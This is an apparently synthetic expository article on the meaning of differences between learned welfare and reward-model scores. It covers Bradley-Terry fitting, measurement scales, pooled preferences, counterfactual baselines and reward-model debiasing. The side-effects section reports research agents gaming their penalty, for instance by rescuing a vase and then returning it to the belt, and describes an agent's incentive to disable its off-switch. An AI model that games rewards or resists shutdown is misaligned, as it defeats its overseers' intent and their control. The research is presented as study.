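# Adding and Subtracting Learned Welfare Scores

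## Learned welfare scores and the marginal values taken from them

A learned welfare score is a trained model's numerical estimate of how good a situation, response or experience is. The model is trained on judgments by people or other models, such as which of two events is more pleasant, which of two answers is better, or how happy a conversation was on a scale from 1 to 7. People subtract one score from another to find what a medicine or a kind remark added, and they sum scores to value a whole conversation, a life or a population. However, these differences and sums may have no clear meaning, even when the model ranks situations very well.

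Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built an early score of this kind in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Crowd workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked the two scenarios in each pair by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the standpoint of a typical American. In one pair, someone eats an apple that looked sweet but turns out sour in the first scenario, and eats a capsule of laundry detergent in the second. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded pairs with substantial disagreement. Using about 23,000 pairs, they trained models to output one number per scenario and tested only whether the more pleasant scenario got the higher number. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) applied the same test to video clips.

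More recent scores concern the models themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* page, from 2026, lists scores for the kinds of conversation that language models have with users. Positive personal reflection scores +2.30, coding scores +0.70, and a jailbreak attempt, in which the user tries to talk the model out of its safety rules, scores −1.63.

### From choices to numbers

Hendrycks and colleagues collected rankings instead of ratings because people struggle to separate similarly good scenarios on a coarse numeric scale, and because the zero and unit of a utility are arbitrary. Getting scores from rankings requires a method that turns many choices between pairs into one number per item.

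The usual device is the Bradley-Terry model. Give each option $i$ a score $r_i$. The chance that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ is then

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect the many assumptions that lead to it. One of them, due to the statistician I. J. Good, matters a great deal for subtraction: odds multiply along a chain. Suppose judges prefer X to Y three times out of four, so the odds are 3 to 1, and prefer Y to Z by the same margin. The model then predicts odds of 9 to 1 for X over Z.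 In scores, each link is a gap of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) and the whole chain is a gap of about 2.2. So differences add up along a chain because the model assumes that they do.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted the Thurstone model to language models' choices. This model treats each option's score as a draw from a bell curve, so it uses the normal curve where Bradley-Terry uses the logistic one. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually fit very similarly.

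The most common use of Bradley-Terry today is in reward models. A reward model is a model trained on human or AI judgments to score responses, and developers then use its score to train another model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction. Take a language model and add a small layer that reads its internal state at the end of a response and outputs one number. Show it a prompt $x$ with two answers, the one the judge chose, $y_c$, and the one the judge rejected, $y_r$. Then adjust the model to reduce the loss

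$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve from the formula above. A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, no gap costs 0.69, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13. The absolute level of either score never enters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

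Ratings are more direct, since a model can learn to predict the number that a judge would give. But Lambert reports that developers who have ratings mostly keep only which answer won. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. If the chosen answer had a rating of 5 and the rejected one a 2, its developers subtracted a margin of 3 from the gap between the model's scores for the two answers inside the loss, which pushed the model towards wider gaps for stronger preferences. They dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

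Choices and ratings can lead to different scores. In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Williams (2026) examines the method behind the *AI Wellbeing* scores. Richard Ren and colleagues put two transcripts into a model's context, as if it had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it more happy or less sad. Separately, they asked it to rate each experience from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures correlated at 0.47 on average, and more closely in the more capable models. Most of the variation in either measure is therefore unexplained by the other, so the same subtraction could give quite different results depending on which measure is used. Williams also doubts that either measure isolates anything like pleasure, since preferences, value judgments or role-play could produce the same answers.

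Using these scores also assumes that one number per item is enough to represent a model's preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven language models and found choices that formed cycles. In a set of moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. In nearly all of the cases they tested, no assignment of single scores with independent noise added could account for the pattern. This held for both moral comparisons and factual ones, such as the populations of cities. A fitting program will still produce one score per item from such data, but the scores will be a compromise between conflicting choices, and a reader can't detect this from the scores alone.

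### What one thing adds

Let $W(S)$ be the score of a situation $S$, and let $a$ be something that could join it: a medicine, a reply, a step in an argument. The marginal value of $a$ in $S$ is

$$W(S \text{ with } a) - W(S)$$

and $S$ without $a$ is the comparison case. When the Center for AI Safety reports that models are happier if users thank them, it is making a claim about a marginal value, that of the thanks.

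Differences between scores learned from choices can be more informative than the scores themselves. As Lambert notes, adding 100 to every Bradley-Terry score changes no predicted choice, so a single score means very little on its own. Subtracting one score from another cancels the 100. But *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that comparisons between scores are meaningful only for items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. If no judge ever compared poems with computer code, even indirectly, the scores of all the poems could rise together without changing how well the model fits the training data.

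Much of the recent demand for marginal values comes from people who train language models on long tasks and want to know which steps led to the result, which a final score can't show. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about conversations with an upset user, where some replies calm the user and others make things worse, but one final score covers them all. *TRACE* (2026) scores every step of an agent that looks up evidence before answering. It uses a frozen copy of the model to measure how probable the correct answer is, given the transcript so far. A score built from that probability rises as the agent gathers useful evidence, and the credit for each action is the score after it minus the score before it. This score measures progress, not welfare, but the subtraction is the same.

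Credit by difference can reward a poor first attempt. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), a model makes a first attempt, sees the result and then corrects it. The correction receives the final score minus the first score as credit. If the first attempt received the same credit, a worse first attempt would receive more for any given final score. The paper therefore credits the first attempt with the whole final score.

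A second use is to put a price on a good. Its price in a given situation is the sum of money that would raise the score as much as the good does. The same method works with other goods in place of money. Mazeika and colleagues report such exchange rates implied by the choices of language models, including two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania.

Marginal values can also be used to reward improvement. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train models to give emotional support to a simulated user, and they represent the user's unmet needs as a distance from a fully supported state. They reward each reply by how much it reduces this distance. The distance that remains after a reply depends mostly on what happened earlier in the conversation, so rewarding replies by that measure would score a poor reply to a user who already feels well above an excellent reply to a user in despair. Models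 trained on the reduction in distance did better on all three of their benchmarks than models trained on the remaining distance.

### Two medicines and a nurse

Take a patient with a single illness. A and C are two medicines for it, and B is a nurse who sees that the patient takes whatever medicine is in the house. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| Present | Score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
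| A | 4 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 4 |
| A and B | 8 |
| A and C | 5 |
| B and C | 8 |
| A, B and C | 9 |

Medicine A adds 4 on its own. With the nurse present it adds 8 − 1 = 7, because the patient now takes it properly. For a patient who already has C it adds only 5 − 4 = 1, because C already does most of what A could do. All three figures are correct marginal values of the same medicine. Whether they are usable depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the size of a difference means anything, whether the gains along every route to the same set of goods add up to the same total, and whether a good adds the same amount whatever other goods are present.

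If the scores came from a Bradley-Terry fit, the gains of 1, 4 and 7 would correspond to judges choosing the situation with A over the one without it 73%, 98.2% and 99.9% of the time. These rates don't show that A does nearly twice as much good beside the nurse as it does alone. A judge who reliably notices a small benefit and a judge who sees an enormous one will both choose it almost every time, and when developers keep only the winner of each comparison, the data don't record how strongly the judge preferred it. The table can't settle the question, because its numbers are invented. Some uses of the scores depend more than others on what kind of scale they form. Pricing by matching needs only the order of the scores, because the right sum of money is the one that makes two situations score the same. A training reward depends fully on the scale, because it uses the size of every difference.

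In the medicine table, the gains from one situation to another have the same total whichever route one takes. Bringing in the nurse and then A gives gains of 1 + 7 = 8. Bringing in A first must also give a total of 8, because both routes end at the table's single entry for A and B together. This holds for any table with one number per combination, however badly the numbers measure welfare. It can fail when a model reads events in order and scores "nurse, then medicine" differently from "medicine, then nurse". It can also fail when the gains are estimated directly instead of by subtracting scores. *EvoClinician* (2026), on agents that question patients and order tests, defines the marginal value of an action as the expected result after taking it minus the average result expected from that point. It cannot compute those expectations exactly, so a language model acting as grader estimates each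 action's contribution directly from the transcript, the final score and the costs. These separate estimates need not sum to the change in any score.

In the table, A adds 4, 7 or 1 depending on what is already there, so it has no single value until the rest of the situation is specified. The gains still add up to the same total along every route, which is easy to mistake for A having a fixed value. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, the first score and the later improvement always sum to the final score, but the same correction might add a different amount to a different first attempt. *SPRM* (2026), which assigns credit to steps of reasoning, accounts for this dependence explicitly. It measures how much the predicted value changes when it removes a step's internal representation, and it computes separate terms for the interactions between nearby steps. The Shapley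 value instead averages a part's gain over every order in which the parts could be added, but the average hides how much that gain varies. A hospital that credits A with its average gain everywhere will undervalue it for a patient who has only the nurse and overvalue it for one who already takes C.

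## What the size of a score difference means

A model can rank situations perfectly even if its scores don't measure how much better one is than another. Suppose it scores a patient at 0 when she is in bed, 1 when she is on her feet and 4 when she is back at work. Taking the square root of each score gives 0, 1 and 2. Both sets of scores rank the three states in the same order, but returning to work adds three times as much as getting out of bed in the first set and the same amount in the second. A researcher who knows only the order of the states has no reason to prefer either set.

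### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Scales differ in how much their numbers can be changed without changing what they represent. On an ordinal scale, the numbers can be changed in any way that keeps their order. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal. It gives gypsum 2, topaz 8 and diamond 10. Although 2 and 8 add up to 10, Nebel points out in *The Sum of Well-Being* that diamond's hardness is not in any sense the sum of gypsum's and topaz's.

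An interval scale, such as Celsius, leaves open only the zero and the unit. One may multiply every score by the same positive number $a$ and add the same constant $b$. The constant cancels in every difference, and the multiplier cancels in every ratio of differences:

$$\frac{(au_3+b)-(au_2+b)}{(au_2+b)-(au_1+b)}=\frac{u_3-u_2}{u_2-u_1}$$

If the patient's scores form an interval scale, her second gain really is three times the first. A ratio scale, such as the one for mass, also has a fixed zero, which is needed for adding levels but not for comparing gains.

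An order alone settles a few comparisons of gains. Going from bed to work is a bigger gain than going from bed to standing on every scale that keeps the order, because the first gain includes the second. Baccelli (2023) argues in *Ordinal Utility Differences* that the usual view that differences are ill-defined under ordinal utility is wrong as it is normally stated. But the order can't settle whether going from bed to standing is a bigger gain than going from standing to work, and most uses of marginal values need comparisons like that one.

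### Comparing one gain with another

To get an interval scale, someone has to compare gains as well as situations. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *Axiomatization of Utility*, imagine a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer. She may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, and her choice shows which trade she gains more from. With enough judgments of this kind, one can look for scores $u$ such that

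$$(x \to w) \succsim (z \to y) \iff u(w)-u(x) \ge u(y)-u(z)$$

where the left side means that moving from $x$ to $w$ is at least as large a gain as moving from $z$ to $y$.

Such scores exist only if the judgments are consistent with one another. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, refer to a 1971 book on measurement by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky for the axioms. The comparisons of gains must form a single ranking without cycles. If one gain is larger than another, undoing it must be a larger loss than undoing the other. If each of two successive steps is at least as large as its counterpart on another route, the two steps combined must be at least as large as the other two combined. Two more technical axioms require enough intermediate situations to match a smaller gain exactly with a step inside a larger one, and rule out any gain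 being infinitely larger than another. Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, derives such scores from simpler and more general conditions.

Given the axioms, we can measure a gain by counting the equal smaller gains that make it up. For example, if two intermediate states divide the change from standing to work into three steps, each as large a gain as getting out of bed, then the whole change is three times as large a gain as getting out of bed. This procedure would rule out the square-root scores.

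Many economists have doubted that choices could supply these judgments. R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that a choice shows which option a person ranks higher, but only introspection shows by how much. Suppes thought that suitably designed choices could show this too, for example by asking how much a person would pay or work for each exchange. But he and Luce wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiment that had tried these methods. Baccelli and Mongin add that a person trades willingly only for something better, so comparing two losses means forcing the person to choose one.

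A more common source of utilities is gambles. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, a person whose preferences among lotteries are consistent behaves as if she were maximizing the average of some utility $u$. If she prefers a coin flip between $w$ and $z$ to a coin flip between $x$ and $y$, then

$$\tfrac12 u(w)+\tfrac12 u(z) > \tfrac12 u(x)+\tfrac12 u(y)$$

and rearranging gives $u(w)-u(x) > u(y)-u(z)$. This looks just like a comparison of gains, but it may owe as much to her attitude to risk. Suppose the patient really does feel that returning to work is three times the gain of getting out of bed, so that her strength of preference is 0, 1, 4, and suppose she also dislikes risk. She might be indifferent between standing for certain and a coin flip between bed and work. Her gambles then imply utilities of 0, 1, 2. Another patient, for whom the two gains are equal and who doesn't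 mind risk, would make the same choices. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *'Cardinal Utility' and Risky Choice*, work out the conditions under which the two scales agree up to a choice of zero and unit, and nothing guarantees that a given person meets them.

Experiments with gambles are also awkward to run. Baccelli and Mongin describe one from 1957 in which Suppes, Donald Davidson and Sidney Siegel needed an event that their subjects considered exactly as likely and as welcome as its opposite. A fair coin didn't work, because the subjects seemed to care whether it landed heads or tails. The experimenters instead used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces, but the data were still inconclusive.

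### What Bradley-Terry training fixes

Choice frequencies can also be used to compare the sizes of score differences. If people choose $w$ over $x$ more reliably than they choose $y$ over $z$, one can take the gap between $w$ and $x$ to be larger. The Bradley-Terry model does this with the logistic curve as its link function.

Its formula determines how much of the score the data can fix. A reward model usually learns from two answers to the same prompt. Take any reward function $r(x,y)$ and add a constant that depends on the prompt: $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$,

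$$r'(x,y_c)-r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c)+C(x)-r(x,y_r)-C(x) = r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

Every predicted choice stays the same, and so does the likelihood of the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves this as a proposition. It goes further than the familiar point that one may add 100 to all the scores, because here each prompt can have its own constant. Across two prompts the constants don't cancel:

$$r'(x_1,y_1)-r'(x_2,y_2) = r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2) + C(x_1)-C(x_2)$$

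If a reward model scores two answers about asthma 3 and 1, and two limericks 2 and 0, the better asthma answer leads the better limerick by 1. Adding 10 to both limericks' scores would leave the model fitting the judges' choices equally well, but the better asthma answer would then trail the better limerick by 9.

A trained network outputs definite numbers for both prompts, but the offset between them comes from the network's starting point, its architecture and its tendency to score similar texts alike. The judges' choices don't determine it. This offset affects the result when someone scores a conversation before and after a user's message and subtracts, because the two scores belong to different prompts. Scores that researchers fit to direct comparisons of whole situations, like the pairs of scenarios and experiences described earlier, don't have this problem as long as the comparisons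 connect all the situations, because they have only one free constant and subtraction removes it.

A reward model's scores need an anchor before they can be compared across prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) needed one to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own constants. The paper added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls them to opposite sides of zero. This makes the models comparable with one another, but only by convention, because it puts the average answer to every prompt near zero. A typical reply to someone in despair therefore gets about the same score as a typical limerick.

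Judges could supply a real anchor by comparing answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this. According to its analysis, answers to different prompts also tend to be further apart in score than answers to the same prompt, which makes the judges' labels more accurate. But a judge choosing between a fine limerick and a mediocre answer about asthma needs instructions on what "better" means, and different instructions will produce different anchors.

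### Easy choices and large benefits

Even within one prompt, the unit of a Bradley-Terry score comes from noise in the judges' choices. Suppose one option is truly better by $u_i-u_j$, and let $s$ measure how noisy the judges are. Then

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{s}\right)$$

and the data fix only the ratio $(u_i-u_j)/s$. If careful judges pick the better answer 88% of the time and hurried judges pick it 73% of the time, the fitted gaps are 2 and 1, although both groups may think the answer better by the same amount.

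Most datasets don't contain such frequencies, because each pair of answers gets a single verdict. *ResponseRank* explains that an unconstrained model can, in principle, keep improving its fit to such verdicts indefinitely by widening the gaps between scores. Regularization and the network's tendency to score similar answers similarly keep the gaps finite, so the size of the gaps depends partly on how the developers trained the model.

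The noise in judges' choices varies between comparisons, so the unit of the scores varies too. An arbitrary unit would do no harm if it were the same for every comparison, since an interval scale leaves its unit open anyway. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Judges will choose correctly almost every time in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry assigns the two improvements the same gap. The spelling choice is easy because nothing else differs between the answers, even though spelling matters less than safety.

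There is still a case for the logistic scale, because its rule that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons can be tested. If the rule holds across many chains, the fitted gaps add up as differences should, and the scores form an interval scale of some quantity. For much the same reason, Baccelli and Mongin include choice probabilities among the ways to derive utility differences.

*ResponseRank* also offers some evidence that the gaps carry information about the strength of preferences. It simulated judges with known utilities, trained models on their choices and correlated the true sizes of the gaps with the fitted ones. The correlation was clearly above zero throughout for ordinary Bradley-Terry models. The paper's own method did better by also using response times, assuming that people decide faster when they have a strong preference. It ranked comparisons by speed only within groups,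 such as one judge's answers, because some people are quicker than others, and it matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. However, each simulated judge followed a single consistent utility function, which is close to the best case for Bradley-Terry. A correlation above zero also falls well short of showing that a gap of 3 represents a preference three times as strong as a gap of 1.

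Whitfill and Slocum's objection still holds, because it concerns what the scale measures. Even a perfect logistic fit would measure how reliably judges can tell two answers apart, not how much an improvement is worth. They prove that no training method that uses only which answer won can always find the model its developer would most prefer. In their example, one model fixes a critical medical error, worth 100, while another makes two small improvements, worth 0.2 each, and so wins on two prompts out of three.

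Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay for each of more than 25,000 improvements to an answer. Stating an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer per item than picking the better answer. They then trained a model so that the differences between its scores matched these amounts. On held-out answers, its squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% smaller than that of a model trained only on people's choices between answers. The amounts also clustered more tightly than Bradley-Terry's logistic curve implies.

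A model trained on payments has an advantage at predicting payments, so the 56% shows only that stated amounts are consistent enough to learn and that choices alone don't reveal them, not that the amounts measure benefit. Nobody actually paid, and the method assumes that each dollar is worth the same to a person however many she has already spent. Training on payments also leaves the prompt constants undetermined, because it compares $r(x,y')-r(x,y)$ with a payment, and $C(x)$ cancels in that difference too. Payments can therefore be used to compare an improvement to one answer with an improvement to another, but not the level of an answer about asthma with the level of a limerick.

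### When judges disagree

So far the judges have shared one set of preferences. In practice, developers pool choices from many people and fit one score. Suppose that 60% of users favour answer X over answer Y by 2, and the other 40% favour Y by 5. Members of the first group choose X 88% of the time and members of the second 0.7% of the time. The pooled frequency is

$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.007 \approx 0.531$$

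so X wins 53% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry gap that reproduces this is $\ln(0.531/0.469) \approx +0.125$. But the average of the users' own gaps is

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 5 = -0.8$$

The fitted gap in the pooled scores has the wrong sign, and it would barely change if the second group's loss were larger. If that group favoured Y by 50 instead of 5, the average gap would fall to −18.8, but the fitted gap would fall only from 0.125 to 0.114. The group already chooses Y nearly every time, so a stronger preference can hardly change the choice data.

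The −0.8 also depends on a unit meaning the same for both groups. Each person's score differences are measured in units of that person's choice noise, so a difference of 5 could mean that someone has a lot at stake or that they choose very consistently. Nebel points out more generally that different people's gains can be added only if they are measured on comparable scales, and nothing in the choices guarantees that.

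*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) explains that the fit would recover a person's utilities up to a constant if it used many random comparisons from that one Bradley-Terry judge, rather than pooling comparisons from different people. Developers can't sort users into groups and fit each group separately, because the users are unlabelled and may each contribute only one comparison.

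Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume that each user's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the feature differences between answers follow a bell curve. Under these assumptions, they find that the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of the users' preferences, weighting each user by the average variance of their choices. The fit therefore gives more weight to users who waver and almost none to those who are nearly certain. For the pair above, the variance is about 0.105 for a member of the first group and 0.007 for a member of the second.

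The pooled choices of different Bradley-Terry judges don't in general follow a Bradley-Terry model, and neither do choices that form cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever choices don't fit the model, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the developers sampled for comparison. So the score gap between two answers can change because other answers appeared more often in the training data, even if no judge changed their mind.

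Aouad and colleagues propose a simple remedy called the sign estimator. Ordinary training uses a loss that depends on the size of the gap between the two answers' scores, while the sign estimator counts only whether the scores put the answers in the order that the user chose. Training uses a smooth approximation of this count, since an ordinary optimizer can't work with a loss that moves in jumps. The sign estimator recovers the order of the average utilities if users' deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation of any given size is as likely in one direction as in the other. The majority's choice then always agrees with the sign of the average utility gap.

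The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people and 43,834 pairs of answers from a public dataset. Each simulated person was a language model prompted with a summary of one real person's survey answers. The average preference was a direction in a space of 2,880 features. The direction found by ordinary training was off by 63 degrees, and the sign estimator's was off by 42. The sign estimator's ranking disagreed with the average preference on 8.2% of pairs, compared with 11.6% for ordinary training. It also did better than a method that used the users' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between users, both methods got worse, but the sign estimator still did better. The simulated users didn't satisfy the symmetry condition, so the method tolerates some asymmetry. But 42 degrees is a large error, and the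 "true" preferences were a language model's guesses about people.

The sign estimator would not correct the ranking in the 60/40 case. The average gap there is −0.8, and users' deviations from it are far from symmetric: +2.8 with a 60% chance and −4.2 with a 40% chance. X still wins 53% of the choices, so the sign estimator also puts X first. It also doesn't generally recover the size of any gap, because it is designed only to get the order right. The exception is when utility is a weighted sum of known features. The direction of the weights then determines every score difference up to a common factor, so we can say that one gain is three times another, but only because the researchers assumed that features combine by addition.

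## Choosing the comparison case and estimating the difference

Even when scores are on an interval scale, the size of a gain depends on which situation's score one subtracts. Suppose a patient with a chest infection scores 2 on Monday, takes a new medicine and scores 8 a week later. She would have scored 7 with no medicine, because most people recover from this infection anyway. If her doctor hadn't prescribed the new medicine, he would have prescribed his usual one, and she would have scored 9.

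| Comparison case | Its score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| the patient before treatment | 2 | +6 |
| the same week with no medicine | 7 | +1 |
| the same week under the doctor's usual practice | 9 | −1 |

The patient improved by 6 points, but the medicine caused only 1 of them, and choosing it over the usual medicine left her 1 point worse off. Crediting the medicine with all 6 points would include the 5 she would have gained without it. The same mistake can also understate a drug's effect. If a patient declines from 5 to 4 on a drug but would have fallen to 2 without it, the drug added 2 points even though her score went down.

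After minus before is popular because both situations happened, so nobody has to work out what would have happened otherwise. The reward for supportive replies in Zhang and colleagues' *MICA* is a difference of this kind, as is the difference between the scores of successive prefixes of a response. However, such a reward also credits a reply when the user was calming down anyway. With minus without removes that credit, but someone must specify a situation that never occurred, including what else is present in it, and estimate its score. Comparing with a default policy also requires choosing the default, which can change the sign of the result. At a hospital whose usual medicine was useless, the same prescription would have gained 1 instead of losing 1.

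### Baselines that reward undoing a good effect

Research on the side effects of AI agents shows how a poorly chosen comparison case can distort behaviour. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study agents that receive a task reward minus a penalty for changing the world:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep an agent that carries a box across a room from breaking vases, without its designers having to list everything it might break.

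If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. In a small simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored. Under two of the three distance measures tested, agents took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It solves the sushi problem, because the customer eats the dish in the baseline too. But in another simulation the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step while the vase is intact. Its best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Agents learned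 to do this under nearly every penalty that counted the rescue as a change.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. At each step, it compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent receives a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward. From then on, the baseline contains a rescued vase, so leaving the vase alone adds no penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with this baseline left the vase off the belt under every distance measure.

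A similar problem arises when the difference is used as a reward instead of a penalty. Suppose a carer's daily reward is the patient's score minus what that score would have been with no care since Monday. If the carer cures the patient on Monday, she earns the same reward again every day after, whereas with a stepwise baseline she would be rewarded for the cure only once.

However, looking only one step ahead misses delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has broken nothing yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and an auxiliary score gives it 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth only 1 more than waiting a step, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. Compared with being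 shut down, it is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of $\gamma = 0.996$. The remedy is to run both branches forward with the agent doing nothing further, and compare the later outcomes. Likewise, a medicine that takes a month to work needs a comparison a month later.

Doing nothing can also be a bad default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. An agent driving it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee, because the crash would spill it too. Following the road would be a better default, but it's hard to define such a default for every task. Comparing welfare scores against doing nothing has the same weakness, because in an emergency almost any treatment shows a large gain over no treatment. This matters for learned scores because *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends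 Turner and colleagues' penalty to arbitrary scoring functions but still measures change from a designated baseline action.

### Removing one feature from a text

Computing with minus without for a text means removing the feature and scoring the text again, but it is hard to change only one feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a reward model's score depends on features such as length or positive sentiment. Comparing the average score of texts that have a feature with the average of texts that lack it doesn't isolate the feature's effect, since the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, negative reviews might contain more typos. Another option is to ask a language model to rewrite each text so that only the feature changes, but GPT-4o, the rewriter used in *RATE*, nearly always corrected typos as well, whatever feature it was asked to change.

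To show the size of the problem, typos were added only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Whether a review begins with a vowel shouldn't affect its reward-model score. One of the reviews with typos scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. If we subtract one score from the other, beginning with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points, but the typos account for the difference.

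Their method rewrites the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the clean version so that it began with a vowel again, and this second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. For a text $y$ that has the feature, the estimate is

$$\delta = R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model, $x$ is the prompt, and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ rewrites $y$ to have the feature if $w=1$ and to lack it if $w=0$. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so its tidying raises both scores and cancels in the difference. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the other two estimates moved further below zero while this one stayed close to it.

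The correction also matters for ordinary reward models. For several leading ones, comparing group averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Some of the bias towards long answers that people attribute to reward models may therefore come from comparing group averages.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the feature. If the rewriter adds polish only when it makes a text more positive, the effect of the polish doesn't cancel out. If a kind remark raises the score more in a tidy answer than in a messy one, the method measures its effect in tidy answers. The feature also has to make sense for the text. When GPT-4o was told to change the sentiment of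 a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it wrote a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the double rewrite to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. People also chose between the two versions, which gave a standard for judging the reward models' scores. On average across the features, the models gave the higher score to the version most people rejected in 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness they did so in more than half. Further training on pairs in which the version with more of the feature was marked as worse reduced the average to 32.5%. People judged only 100 pairs per feature, and these rates don't measure how far apart the two scores were.

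*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds the neurons in a reward model whose activity correlates with a bias such as length, and holds them at fixed values while the model scores both answers. Because this method doesn't rewrite the answers, it can't add typos or polish, but a neuron that correlates with length may also correlate with something worth rewarding, such as thoroughness.

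*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic problem that language models react to almost any edit. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and just paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The paper therefore compares each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. In its reanalysis of an earlier study of medical triage, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than the paraphrase's.

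Yang and colleagues' method can still detect real effects. Changing a biography from male to female lowered a model's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, although this rarely changed its answer. They found the effect by averaging signed differences, which tends to cancel random reactions to wording, whereas counting changed answers adds them up. They also note that a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, which makes the test stricter, so failing it doesn't prove that a feature has no effect.

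### How the errors in two scores combine

Suppose now that the comparison case is settled and both texts are exactly as intended. The scores still contain errors. If these have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the error in the difference is

$$\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0$$

Suppose the true gain is 0.3 and each score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5. If the errors are independent, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25+0.25}\approx 0.71$, and the estimated gain has the wrong sign about 34% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{0.05}\approx 0.22$ and the sign is wrong only about 9% of the time. The individual scores are equally accurate in both cases. The difference is as noisy as a single score when the correlation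 is 0.5, and noisier when the correlation is lower.

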